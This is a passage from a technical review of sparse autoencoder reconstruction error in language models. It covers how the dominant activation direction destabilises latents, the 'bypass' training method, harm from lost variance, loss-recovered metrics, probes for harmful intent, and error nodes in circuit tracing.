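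The unstable latents are those that point partly along PC1. Delisle and Tan measured alignment by the squared cosine between a latent's decoder direction and PC1. Latents with an alignment below 0.01 recurred at the normal rate. Each SAE had 38 to 106 partly aligned latents, about 1% of the latents in use. At most 2.6% of the partly aligned latents recurred. Half of the SAEs had one or two latents with an alignment of at least 0.6, and those recurred in every run.

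A small construction explains how this can happen. Suppose that the activation is av, where v is PC1 and a is positive. One latent with direction v and strength a reconstructs it exactly. But so do two latents with the directions

d₊ = v cos θ + u sin θ and d₋ = v cos θ − u sin θ

if each has a strength of a/(2 cos θ). Here u is any direction perpendicular to v, and θ is any angle between 0° and 90°. The parts along u cancel, and the parts along v add up to a. Since both u and θ are arbitrary, there are infinitely many exact solutions. (Two more latents, pointing the opposite way, cover negative values of a.)

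With v = (1, 0), u = (0, 1) and θ = 60°, the two directions are (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87). Reconstructing an activation of (10, 0) takes both at a strength of 10. If another SAE uses the same angle but a u perpendicular to this one, its latents have a cosine similarity of only cos² θ = 0.25 with the first SAE's latents, so neither of the first SAE's latents recurs in the second.

The construction also explains why such latents seem so important. Removing both latents leaves a squared error of 100, all of it along PC1. Removing only one also leaves a squared error of 100, but 75 of that lies along u because nothing cancels the remaining latent's component in that direction. At angles above 60°, removing one latent increases the reconstruction error more than removing both.

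Real SAEs show the same cancellation. For the 50 most important latents in GPT-2, two Pythia models and Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each latent's contribution that lies outside PC1. This caused 88–100% as much harm as removing the whole latent, even though it left the reconstruction of PC1 intact.

The proof covers only activations that consist entirely of PC1, and the alternatives may not be equally good in practice. In eight models, Delisle and Tan retrained only the group of latents most aligned with PC1, using 40 random starting points in total. No restart came within 1% of the original group's error after the same amount of training. Training finds different solutions from different seeds, but one cannot simply replace part of one solution with part of another.

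### The effect of an L1 penalty

Unlike TopK, an L1 penalty would favor the aligned solution, because the pair's total strength, a/cos θ, is always greater than the single aligned latent's strength, a. In the numerical example, these strengths are 20 and 10, so the penalty is twice as large for the pair.

Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK SAEs for GPT-2. At the largest weight they tried, the share of the 50 most important latents that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. L0 fell only from 64.0 to 63.5, and reconstruction improved slightly. In ReLU SAEs, which always have an L1 penalty, 95–100% of the top 50 recurred in all eight models tested. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs had the same problem as TopK SAEs in the models with the most dominant PC1.

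However, the penalty did not gather PC1 into a single latent, as the construction suggests it should. The number of partly aligned latents in GPT-2 rose from 65 to about 1,300, and they still made up 73% of the top 50, but most of them now recurred. The method is also sensitive to the setup. In a second GPT-2 setup, the same penalty weight made training collapse, leaving almost no active latents.

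Starting one latent exactly along PC1 had the opposite result. The typical number of partly aligned latents fell from 65 to one, and recurrence among the top 50 rose from 5.5% to 68%, but the error outside PC1 rose from 14.9% to 16.5% of the variance there, and many more latents died. So the solution that looks best in the construction was not the best starting point for training.

### How PC1 hides reconstruction error

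FVU is an average over directions, weighted by their variance. If w is PC1's share of the variance, then

total FVU = w × (FVU along PC1) + (1 − w) × (FVU outside PC1)

Delisle and Tan call the last quantity content FVU. Their SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, with less than 0.3% of the total error lying along it, so to a close approximation

content FVU = total FVU/(1 − w)

If PC1 holds 97% of the variance, a total FVU of 0.4% means a content FVU of 0.004/0.03, or about 13%. The extreme case is Qwen-2.5-7B, where PC1 holds 99.89% of the variance. Its SAEs explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

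The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B look more than 100 times as accurate as those for Gemma 2 2B by total FVU, but they are considerably worse by content FVU.

### Training without PC1

Delisle and Tan's remedy, which they call bypass, has three steps:

1. Estimate the mean activation and PC1 from the training data.
2. Subtract both the mean and the PC1 component from every activation, and train the SAE on the remainder.
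3. Add the exact PC1 component and the mean back to the SAE's reconstruction before passing it to the language model.

The language model therefore still receives the signal behind its attention sinks. The table compares ordinary TopK SAEs with SAEs trained this way.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU, ordinary | Content FVU, ordinary | Content FVU, bypass | Top 50 recurring, ordinary | Top 50 recurring, bypass |
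|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 13.7% | 5.5% | 73% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 22.3% | 6% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 24.3% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 21.8% | 6% | 99.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% | 20.6% | 87% | 93.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 21.5% | 92% | 94.5% |

Recurrence among the most important latents improved greatly wherever it had been poor. In Qwen-2.5-7B, content error also fell by a third, and the increase in the language model's loss caused by the SAE's reconstructions fell by 44%, from 0.115 to 0.065 nats. In the other models measured, content error fell by only 1–5% and the loss increase by 1–11%.

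Bypass uses one extra number per token, but this accounts for little of the gain in Qwen. When bypass used 63 latents plus the PC1 value, matching the ordinary SAE's total of 64, 99% of the improvement in content error remained in Qwen, and 68–80% remained in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B.

Removing the dominant direction probably helps mainly by freeing latents for other content. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, about 63 of an ordinary SAE's 64 active latents had directions at least partly aligned with PC1. This makes sense because even a 2% error in a component of 1,000 adds 400 to the squared error, more than the entire variance outside PC1 in the earlier example. In Qwen, the ordinary SAE also used about 27 such latents on an average token without massive activations, compared with one to three in the other two models. That may be why Qwen gained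 so much more.

The large gains in recurrence are weaker evidence about the quality of the dictionary, because Delisle and Tan got nearly the same improvement from ordinary SAEs by leaving out every latent with an alignment of at least 0.01 before choosing the top 50. In GPT-2, excluding the first token of each passage from the importance measurement was enough to raise recurrence from 5.5% to 70% without retraining. Across the whole dictionary, recurrence stayed between 44% and 68%.

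Practical tests also gave mixed results. Explanations of the top latents predicted their firing better after bypass in GPT-2, Qwen and the three Pythia models tested, but worse in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Classifiers that used 20 latents changed in accuracy by less than one percentage point on average in every model. Another test edited five latents to switch a verb between "is" and "are". Bypass raised the success rate in Pythia-1.4B from 0% to 37.5%, but simply excluding the aligned latents from the ranking raised it to 31.9%. Gemma 2 2B stayed at about 64% with every method.

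### Whitening and filtering

Whitening, which equalises the variance of all directions, reduces PC1's influence without singling it out. Delisle and Tan compared it with bypass on Qwen-2.5-7B. They also tried removing the tokens with the largest activations from the training data.

| Method | Total FVU | Content FVU | Language model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 0.040% | 32.3% | 2.505 |
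| Bypass, 63 latents plus PC1 | 0.025% | 20.2% | 2.465 |
| Whitening | 0.096% | 19.6% | 2.465 |
| Filtering large activations | 31.5% | over 25,000% | 2.866 |

Whitening reduced content error slightly more than bypass did, but total error rose to 2.4 times the ordinary level. In the whitened data, an error along PC1 counts no more than an error in any other direction, but it grows when the data is returned to its original scale. In Qwen, the language model's loss was the same for both methods, so the extra error along PC1 seems to have done little harm. In GPT-2, whitening led to a higher loss than an ordinary SAE did.

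Filtering fails badly when the SAE must reconstruct the tokens excluded from training. On ordinary tokens, however, filtering was about as accurate as bypass for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. For these models, researchers could leave the massive tokens unmodified and use the SAE only on the rest.

Sarawatula and Klindt, who focused less on PC1, tested whitening on two models and found that its benefits depended on the SAE architecture. For ReLU SAEs, whitening improved a score for removing spurious correlations by 54% and raised a score for how selectively latents affect one concept from 0.02 to 0.10. It did not significantly change either score for TopK SAEs. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that whitening may worsen reconstruction by making the SAE use some of its capacity on directions that contain only noise, which bypass avoids because it leaves the scale of all other directions unchanged.

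### Wider dense channels

Bypass is a one-dimensional version of the dense side channel that Engels and colleagues proposed. The natural extension is to bypass more directions, or to train the sparse and dense parts together.

Delisle and Tan reconstructed each activation from PC1 and the next 64 principal components, which suggests how much a dense channel could capture on its own. In the nine models tested, this left 34–74% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, while ordinary SAEs with 64 active latents left 12–32%. Most of the content is therefore not confined to a few dozen dense directions. Combining a dense channel with an SAE could still work better than either alone, because the first few components hold much more variance than the later ones.

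PC1 accounted for almost all of the instability in the top latents, and removing more directions did little to improve stability. In a test on Pythia-160M, with SAEs trained on only 1 million tokens, removing PC1 raised recurrence among the top 50 latents from 4% to 86%. Removing 2 to 50 components gave recurrence between 74% and 90%, with no steady trend.

Another option is to prevent massive activations in the model itself. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in each attention head. It performed as well as the standard model but had no massive activations. In DINOv2, an image model, extra tokens known as registers reduce PC1's share of the variance in image patches from 96% to 4%. Delisle and Tan found that total and content FVU were almost equal in the model with registers, but content FVU was 44%, compared with 34% in the standard model.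 The two models have different activations, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they provide no evidence that massive activations cause most of the content error.

### Whether PC1 is a dense component

The language model depends on PC1. When Delisle and Tan replaced its value on every token with the overall average, GPT-2's loss rose from 3.93 to 4.73 and Qwen's from 2.58 to 8.44. Doing the same to a random direction had almost no effect. How an SAE divides PC1 among latents depends largely on the training objective, since an L1 penalty made the division far more consistent without changing the activations.

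It is less clear that PC1 is dense, meaning present on most tokens. Delisle and Tan found very large activations on only 1.4–2.9% of tokens in the three models where they counted them. When they left out the first position and recalculated PC1, its share of the variance fell from about 97% to 3–4% in GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. In these models, PC1 is better described as a rare but very large signal. It also carries little information there, since replacing its value with the average for each token position barely changed the loss.

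Qwen and the Pythia models differ in that PC1 still held most of the variance without the first position (99.7% in Qwen and 92% in Pythia-1.4B). In Qwen, replacing PC1 with its average at each position raised the loss to 4.44, so the model depends on how PC1 varies across inputs at the same position. Delisle and Tan's counts imply that Qwen's aligned latents fire on roughly 26% of tokens on average, compared with about 5% in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B. PC1 therefore produces dense latents in some models and mostly sparse ones in others. In Gemma 2 2B, the pair of latents that Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found along PC1 is dense, even though Gemma Scope leaves out the special tokens where massive activations are strongest.

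The results partly support both views. When PC1 had its own channel, latents aligned with it disappeared in GPT-2 and most of the error remained in every model, as the dense view predicted. In Qwen, where PC1 had used up much of the SAE's capacity, the other latents improved, as the training view predicted. Delisle and Tan grouped latents by direction rather than by how often they fire, so their results don't show how many other dense latents remained.

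These results also do not show that the remaining error, 11–28% of the variance outside PC1, is permanent. The SAEs were small and trained on little data. In GPT-2, doubling the width twice reduced content FVU from 17.6% to 14.9% and then to 13.1%, and doubling k to 128 reduced it to 11.3%. Missing features could account for much of the remainder.

### How much earlier evidence this affects

Delisle and Tan also measured 44 publicly released SAEs, along with others for Qwen3-8B and Pythia-160M. For most Gemma Scope SAEs, content FVU was only about 4–6% higher than total FVU. The difference was also small for the released Llama 3.1 8B SAEs and for OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, which normalise each activation first. In Gemma Scope 2, content FVU was typically about twice the total FVU. For example, one SAE at layer 13 of Gemma 3 1B had a total FVU of 12% and a content FVU of 27%.

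Gemma Scope's middle layers are an exception. Content FVU is 25% higher than total FVU at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and 56% higher at layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B. Engels and colleagues did most of their work at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They excluded each passage's first 200 tokens, which may reduce the gap between content and total FVU but doesn't necessarily eliminate it.

Even there, the correction would not remove the error floor. PC1's share of the variance is a property of the activations, so it doesn't depend on the SAE's width. At layer 21, the ratio of content FVU to total FVU was 1.555 for SAEs with both 16,000 and 128,000 latents. Dividing every error on a scaling curve by the same 1 − w leaves the exponent unchanged and raises the floor by the same factor as every other error.

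## Whether the language model uses what the autoencoder loses

An explanation in terms of SAE latents could be complete even with an FVU of 20% if the language model's later layers did not use the part of the activation that the SAE loses. If they do use it, any such explanation leaves out part of the computation.

The cross-entropy test replaces activations with their reconstructions and measures how much worse the model's predictions get. But a reconstruction can add false components as well as lose content, for example when a latent fires by mistake. If an SAE loses a signal that the model doesn't use and adds a false component along a direction that it does use, predictions get worse only because of the false component. Worse predictions therefore show that the model is sensitive to the error, but not that the error contains information the model uses.

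### Comparison with random errors

In March 2024, the interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors change a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size. He used SAEs with about 24,600 latents on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, and 2 million tokens of text. For each activation x, he picked a random point at the same distance from x as the SAE's reconstruction. He then ran the rest of the model once from the reconstruction and once from the random point. He compared each run's next-token probabilities with the original ones using KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they diverge.

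The reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer. Errors that build up over a passage can't explain this gap, because the ratio stayed above 2 when Gurnee replaced the activation of just one token. For many tokens, the reconstruction changed the predictions about as much as a typical random point did, and for many others it changed them far more. The gap was smaller for SAEs on attention outputs, with ratios from 0.9 to 1.7.

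Uniform shrinkage does not explain the gap. A reconstruction that is too short might disturb the model through its length alone, but the gap remained when Gurnee adjusted the lengths of the vectors to control for this. The control doesn't fully rule out shrinkage that affects some latents more than others, because that also changes the direction of the reconstruction.

The random points may also have been too weak a baseline. Suppose that only 10% of the activation's dimensions affect the output, and that harm is proportional to the error's squared length within them. A random error has, on average, 10% of its squared length in those dimensions. If activations vary mostly in the dimensions that the model uses, an SAE's errors might have 30% of their squared length there and do three times as much harm as random errors of the same length, without being unusual in any other way.

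### A fairer baseline

Two later studies of GPT-2 small looked for a better comparison. In the table, x is the current activation, and x₁ and x₂ are activations from unrelated texts.

| Direction of the change | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| Random, with every direction equally likely | Whether SAE error does more harm than unstructured noise |
| x₁ − x, towards another activation | Whether it does more harm than swapping the current content for other content |
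| x₁ − x₂, the difference between two other activations | Whether it does more harm than ordinary variation added to the current content |

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, studied how the model responds to changes in its activations, though they did not test SAE errors. Changing a real activation had almost no effect until the change reached a certain size, a pattern they call a plateau. The plateau ended sooner when they moved the activation towards another real one than when they moved it towards a synthetic one with the same mean and covariance. They tentatively suggest that the model suppresses small amounts of noise spread over many features, but not a change concentrated in a few.

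*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found a flaw in that comparison. The direction x₁ − x contains −x, so moving along it also removes the current activation, which an SAE's error doesn't necessarily do. When the direction was x₁ − x₂ instead, the difference between real and synthetic activations nearly vanished. Heimersheim has since added a note to the earlier report saying he is less confident in its result about directions.

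Lee and Heimersheim then repeated Gurnee's test. They confirmed that reconstructions do much more harm than random points, but changes along x₁ − x₂ generally did about as much harm as the reconstructions. At layer 6, the two did nearly equal harm for SAEs with a range of L0 values. The match was much less consistent at other layers, and they leave that unresolved.

So Gurnee's measurement holds up, but his description of the errors as pathological mostly doesn't. The errors are still evidence against the idea that SAEs discard only noise. On average, they do about as much harm as a change along x₁ − x₂, which under the superposition hypothesis adds and removes many real features at once. If SAEs lost mainly variance that the model doesn't use, their errors should do clearly less harm than that.

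*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations out of SAE latents. These lacked the plateaus found around real activations, even when the latents were combined with realistic statistics and geometry, so real activations are more than "bags of SAE latents". The difference could come from some further property of the latents, as the paper suggests, or from something in the part of the activations that SAEs lose.

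### Harm from linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues tested whether only one part of the error causes the damage. They split the error into a linear part, which a linear map can predict from the activation, and a nonlinear part, which is the rest. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they replaced activations with the reconstruction plus one of these parts and measured how much of the damage each part repaired. If the model did not use one part, restoring it should repair almost nothing.

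Restoring either part of the error improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, though the linear error perhaps helped slightly more than expected for its size. Neither part is therefore just noise to the model. The nonlinear error matters most because it makes up about five sixths of the estimated error floor at this layer. If the fitted curve is right, wider SAEs would still leave error that harms predictions.

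The test provides little evidence about where the error comes from. Restoring the nonlinear error brings back lost content, but it also cancels false components that the SAE added, and both should improve predictions. Either a dense signal that the model uses or faulty training would produce this result. If features are curved, the error should do the most harm where the model needs an exact position on a manifold, but an average over all tokens can't show whether it does.

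The pair of dense latents that regulates the model's confidence shows that dense signals can matter. But the SAE had captured that signal, so the pair is not evidence about the signals in the error.

### Variance that matters more or less

The rough proportionality between error and harm describes SAEs trained only to reconstruct activations, and other training objectives can change it. End-to-end SAEs, which Lee and Heimersheim also tested, are trained to preserve the model's output instead of the activation. They generally have large reconstruction errors but a small effect on predictions.

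*ReSAE* (2026) reports similar results for SAEs that learn a residual target instead of the whole activation. When reconstructions replaced the activations at four layers of Pythia-1.4B at once, with 320 active latents per token, the model's loss rose from 2.260 to 2.398. These SAEs explained less variance than ordinary ones at every sparsity level but preserved predictions better, at least when each SAE received the clean activation. Results were worse when later SAEs received activations that earlier replacements had already altered.

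Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared transcoders, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input, with a sparsified MLP, which keeps only the layer's most active neurons and passes the result through a trained linear map. In Gemma 3 4B, the sparsified MLP left a much larger fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) than transcoders did but changed the model's predictions less. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

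The comparison favours the neurons somewhat, because the linear map was trained partly to preserve predictions. A second result avoids this problem. Adding more terms to the neuron-based reconstruction lowered its FVU without improving the language model's predictions, so at least some of the variance in MLP outputs seems to have little effect on them.

FVU also poorly predicts how well latents explain behaviour. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) examines how well the separate effects of latents predict their combined effect. Across six SAEs at one site in Gemma 3 1B, FVU on a prompt had a correlation of −0.01 to −0.11 with mistakes about the sign of an effect. A lower FVU therefore doesn't necessarily mean a better account of what the latents do, although this result doesn't measure the harm from the reconstruction error.

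Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *ScopeSAE* that discarding the error improves predictions. They trained a single SAE on several layers of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct and replaced each token's activation with the SAE's reconstruction at only one of those layers. With 64 active latents, the model's loss fell by 0.20 nats, while an ordinary TopK SAE at a fixed layer raised it by 0.10. They argue that the SAE removes parts of the activation that don't help with the prediction. But their method chooses the layer by calculating which activation most supports the true next token, so the choice can give the model information about the token it is supposed to predict. The lower loss is therefore weak evidence that the discarded part was useless.

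### Why "loss recovered" can look too good

Gao and colleagues objected that loss recovered gives even poor SAEs high scores because it uses a zero baseline, and this objection still applies to recent work. The figures for the ordinary TopK SAE in Zeng and colleagues' study imply that 0.10 nats of added loss corresponds to a loss-recovered score of roughly 98–99%.

A language model's loss falls very slowly with training compute, so a small increase can undo a large share of the training. For illustration, suppose that loss is proportional to compute^(−0.05), that the normal loss is 2.0 nats and that the loss with zeros is 12. A model with an SAE then performs like one trained with the following share of the compute:

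| Loss with the SAE | Loss recovered | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.02 | 99.8% | 82% |
| 2.1 | 99% | 38% |
| 2.2 | 98% | 15% |
| 2.5 | 95% | 1.2% |
| 4.0 | 80% | 0.0001% |

The exponent is only illustrative, but the result for 98% resembles what Gao and colleagues found for GPT-4, where a score of 98.2% corresponded to 10% of the compute. Anders and Bloom (2024) wrote in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs considered good at the time recovered 80–99% of the loss, and that at 80% the language model performed like a much smaller one.

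The average loss can also hide damage to particular abilities. If the model needs some ability on one token in a thousand, and losing it raises the loss on those tokens by 5 nats, the average rises by only 0.005 nats. In the example above, that would lower the score by 0.05 percentage points.

Anders and Bloom measured this kind of damage with LAMBADA, a test in which a model must predict the last word of a passage. GPT-2 small answered 26.6% of 1,000 questions correctly. Reconstructions at early layers barely affected its accuracy, while those at late layers lowered it appreciably. The SAEs at layers 10 and 11 raised the loss on these passages by about the same amount, but the one at layer 11 lowered accuracy more.

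The loss also depends only on the probability of the true next token. Suppose a model gives that token a probability of 20% and another token 80%. If a reconstruction moves the whole 80% to a third token, the model makes a different prediction, but the loss stays the same and the score is 100%. KL divergence, which Gurnee used, would increase.

### Probes trained on reconstructions

Another way to find out what an SAE loses is to look for a known concept in its reconstructions. Smith and colleagues did this for harmful intent, at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT. They trained linear classifiers, known as probes, on about 4,000 examples to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Some of the harmful requests contained jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get around a model's safety training. The researchers then tested the probes on similar examples and on 3,850 others from different datasets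 with different jailbreaks.

They measured each probe's AUROC, the probability that it gives a random harmful request a higher score than a random harmless one. Probes trained on the original activations scored 1.0 on similar examples and above 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The table shows how much lower probes trained on SAE reconstructions scored.

| SAE | Loss of AUROC on similar examples | Loss of AUROC on unfamiliar examples |
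|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Gemma Scope, further trained on chat data | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

A loss of 0.048 means that the probe ranks about 5% of pairs in the wrong order instead of less than 0.1%. A standard test on similar examples would have missed almost all of this loss. The reconstructions probably keep enough cues to separate the familiar requests but lose or weaken some of the information that identifies harmful intent in general.

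Further training on chat data recovered only about a fifth of the loss on unfamiliar examples. We would expect more improvement if the SAE had mainly been missing chat-specific features. However, the additional training was short, and Smith and colleagues warn that their setup may be noisy.

These results show that SAEs lose information of practical value, but not that the model uses it, because a probe can combine many signals in a way that no later layer does. Replacing activations tests whether the model is sensitive to the error, while probes test whether useful information is missing, so neither result establishes the other.

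### Error terms in circuit analysis

The lost part causes a practical problem when researchers trace circuits, the chains of interacting features behind a particular output, because simply replacing parts of the model with a sparse substitute often changes the output. In Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025), replacing a model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder left the output the same in only about half of cases.

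Researchers therefore add the error back as a separate term. In 2024, Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced sparse feature circuits, which treat each SAE's error as a node alongside the latents. The attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* have an error node for every layer and token. The graph then accounts by construction for the model's full computation on a given prompt, but nobody can interpret the error nodes.

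Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, measured how much of a graph depends on error nodes. They trained four kinds of cross-layer transcoder on Qwen3-8B and built graphs for 100 prompts. Their completeness score is the average share of a node's direct input that comes from latents or input tokens instead of error nodes. Their replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the input tokens without passing through an error node.

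| Transcoder | Active latents per token, all layers | FVU | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.897 | 0.589 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.894 | 0.577 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.889 | 0.578 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.902 | 0.617 |

Even in the best case, about 38% of the influence on the output comes from error nodes. The completeness scores are much better because they cover only one step at a time, and small gaps at each step compound over a long path. If each step backwards has a 90% chance of avoiding an error node, a path of five steps has only a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of avoiding them all.

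These scores don't directly measure harm. They add up the absolute sizes of influences, so two large errors that cancel still count in full. They also depend on how many latents are active. JumpReLU had the highest FVU but the second-highest replacement score, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to its larger number of active latents. The prompts also weren't typical text, since the researchers chose ones where the model correctly predicted a rare word that hadn't appeared earlier.

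Two methods can partly reduce the unexplained share. Engels and colleagues suggest using latents from earlier parts of the model to explain some of the error, but in their test these explained at most about 10% of it. The other method is to build graphs from the model's own neurons. A graph with every neuron needs no error nodes for the MLP layers, but it is far too large to read. When Shabalin and Piotrowski limited the number of active units to between 10 and 100, pruned neurons had lower replacement scores than Gemma Scope transcoders, so error made up a larger share of the neuron graphs.
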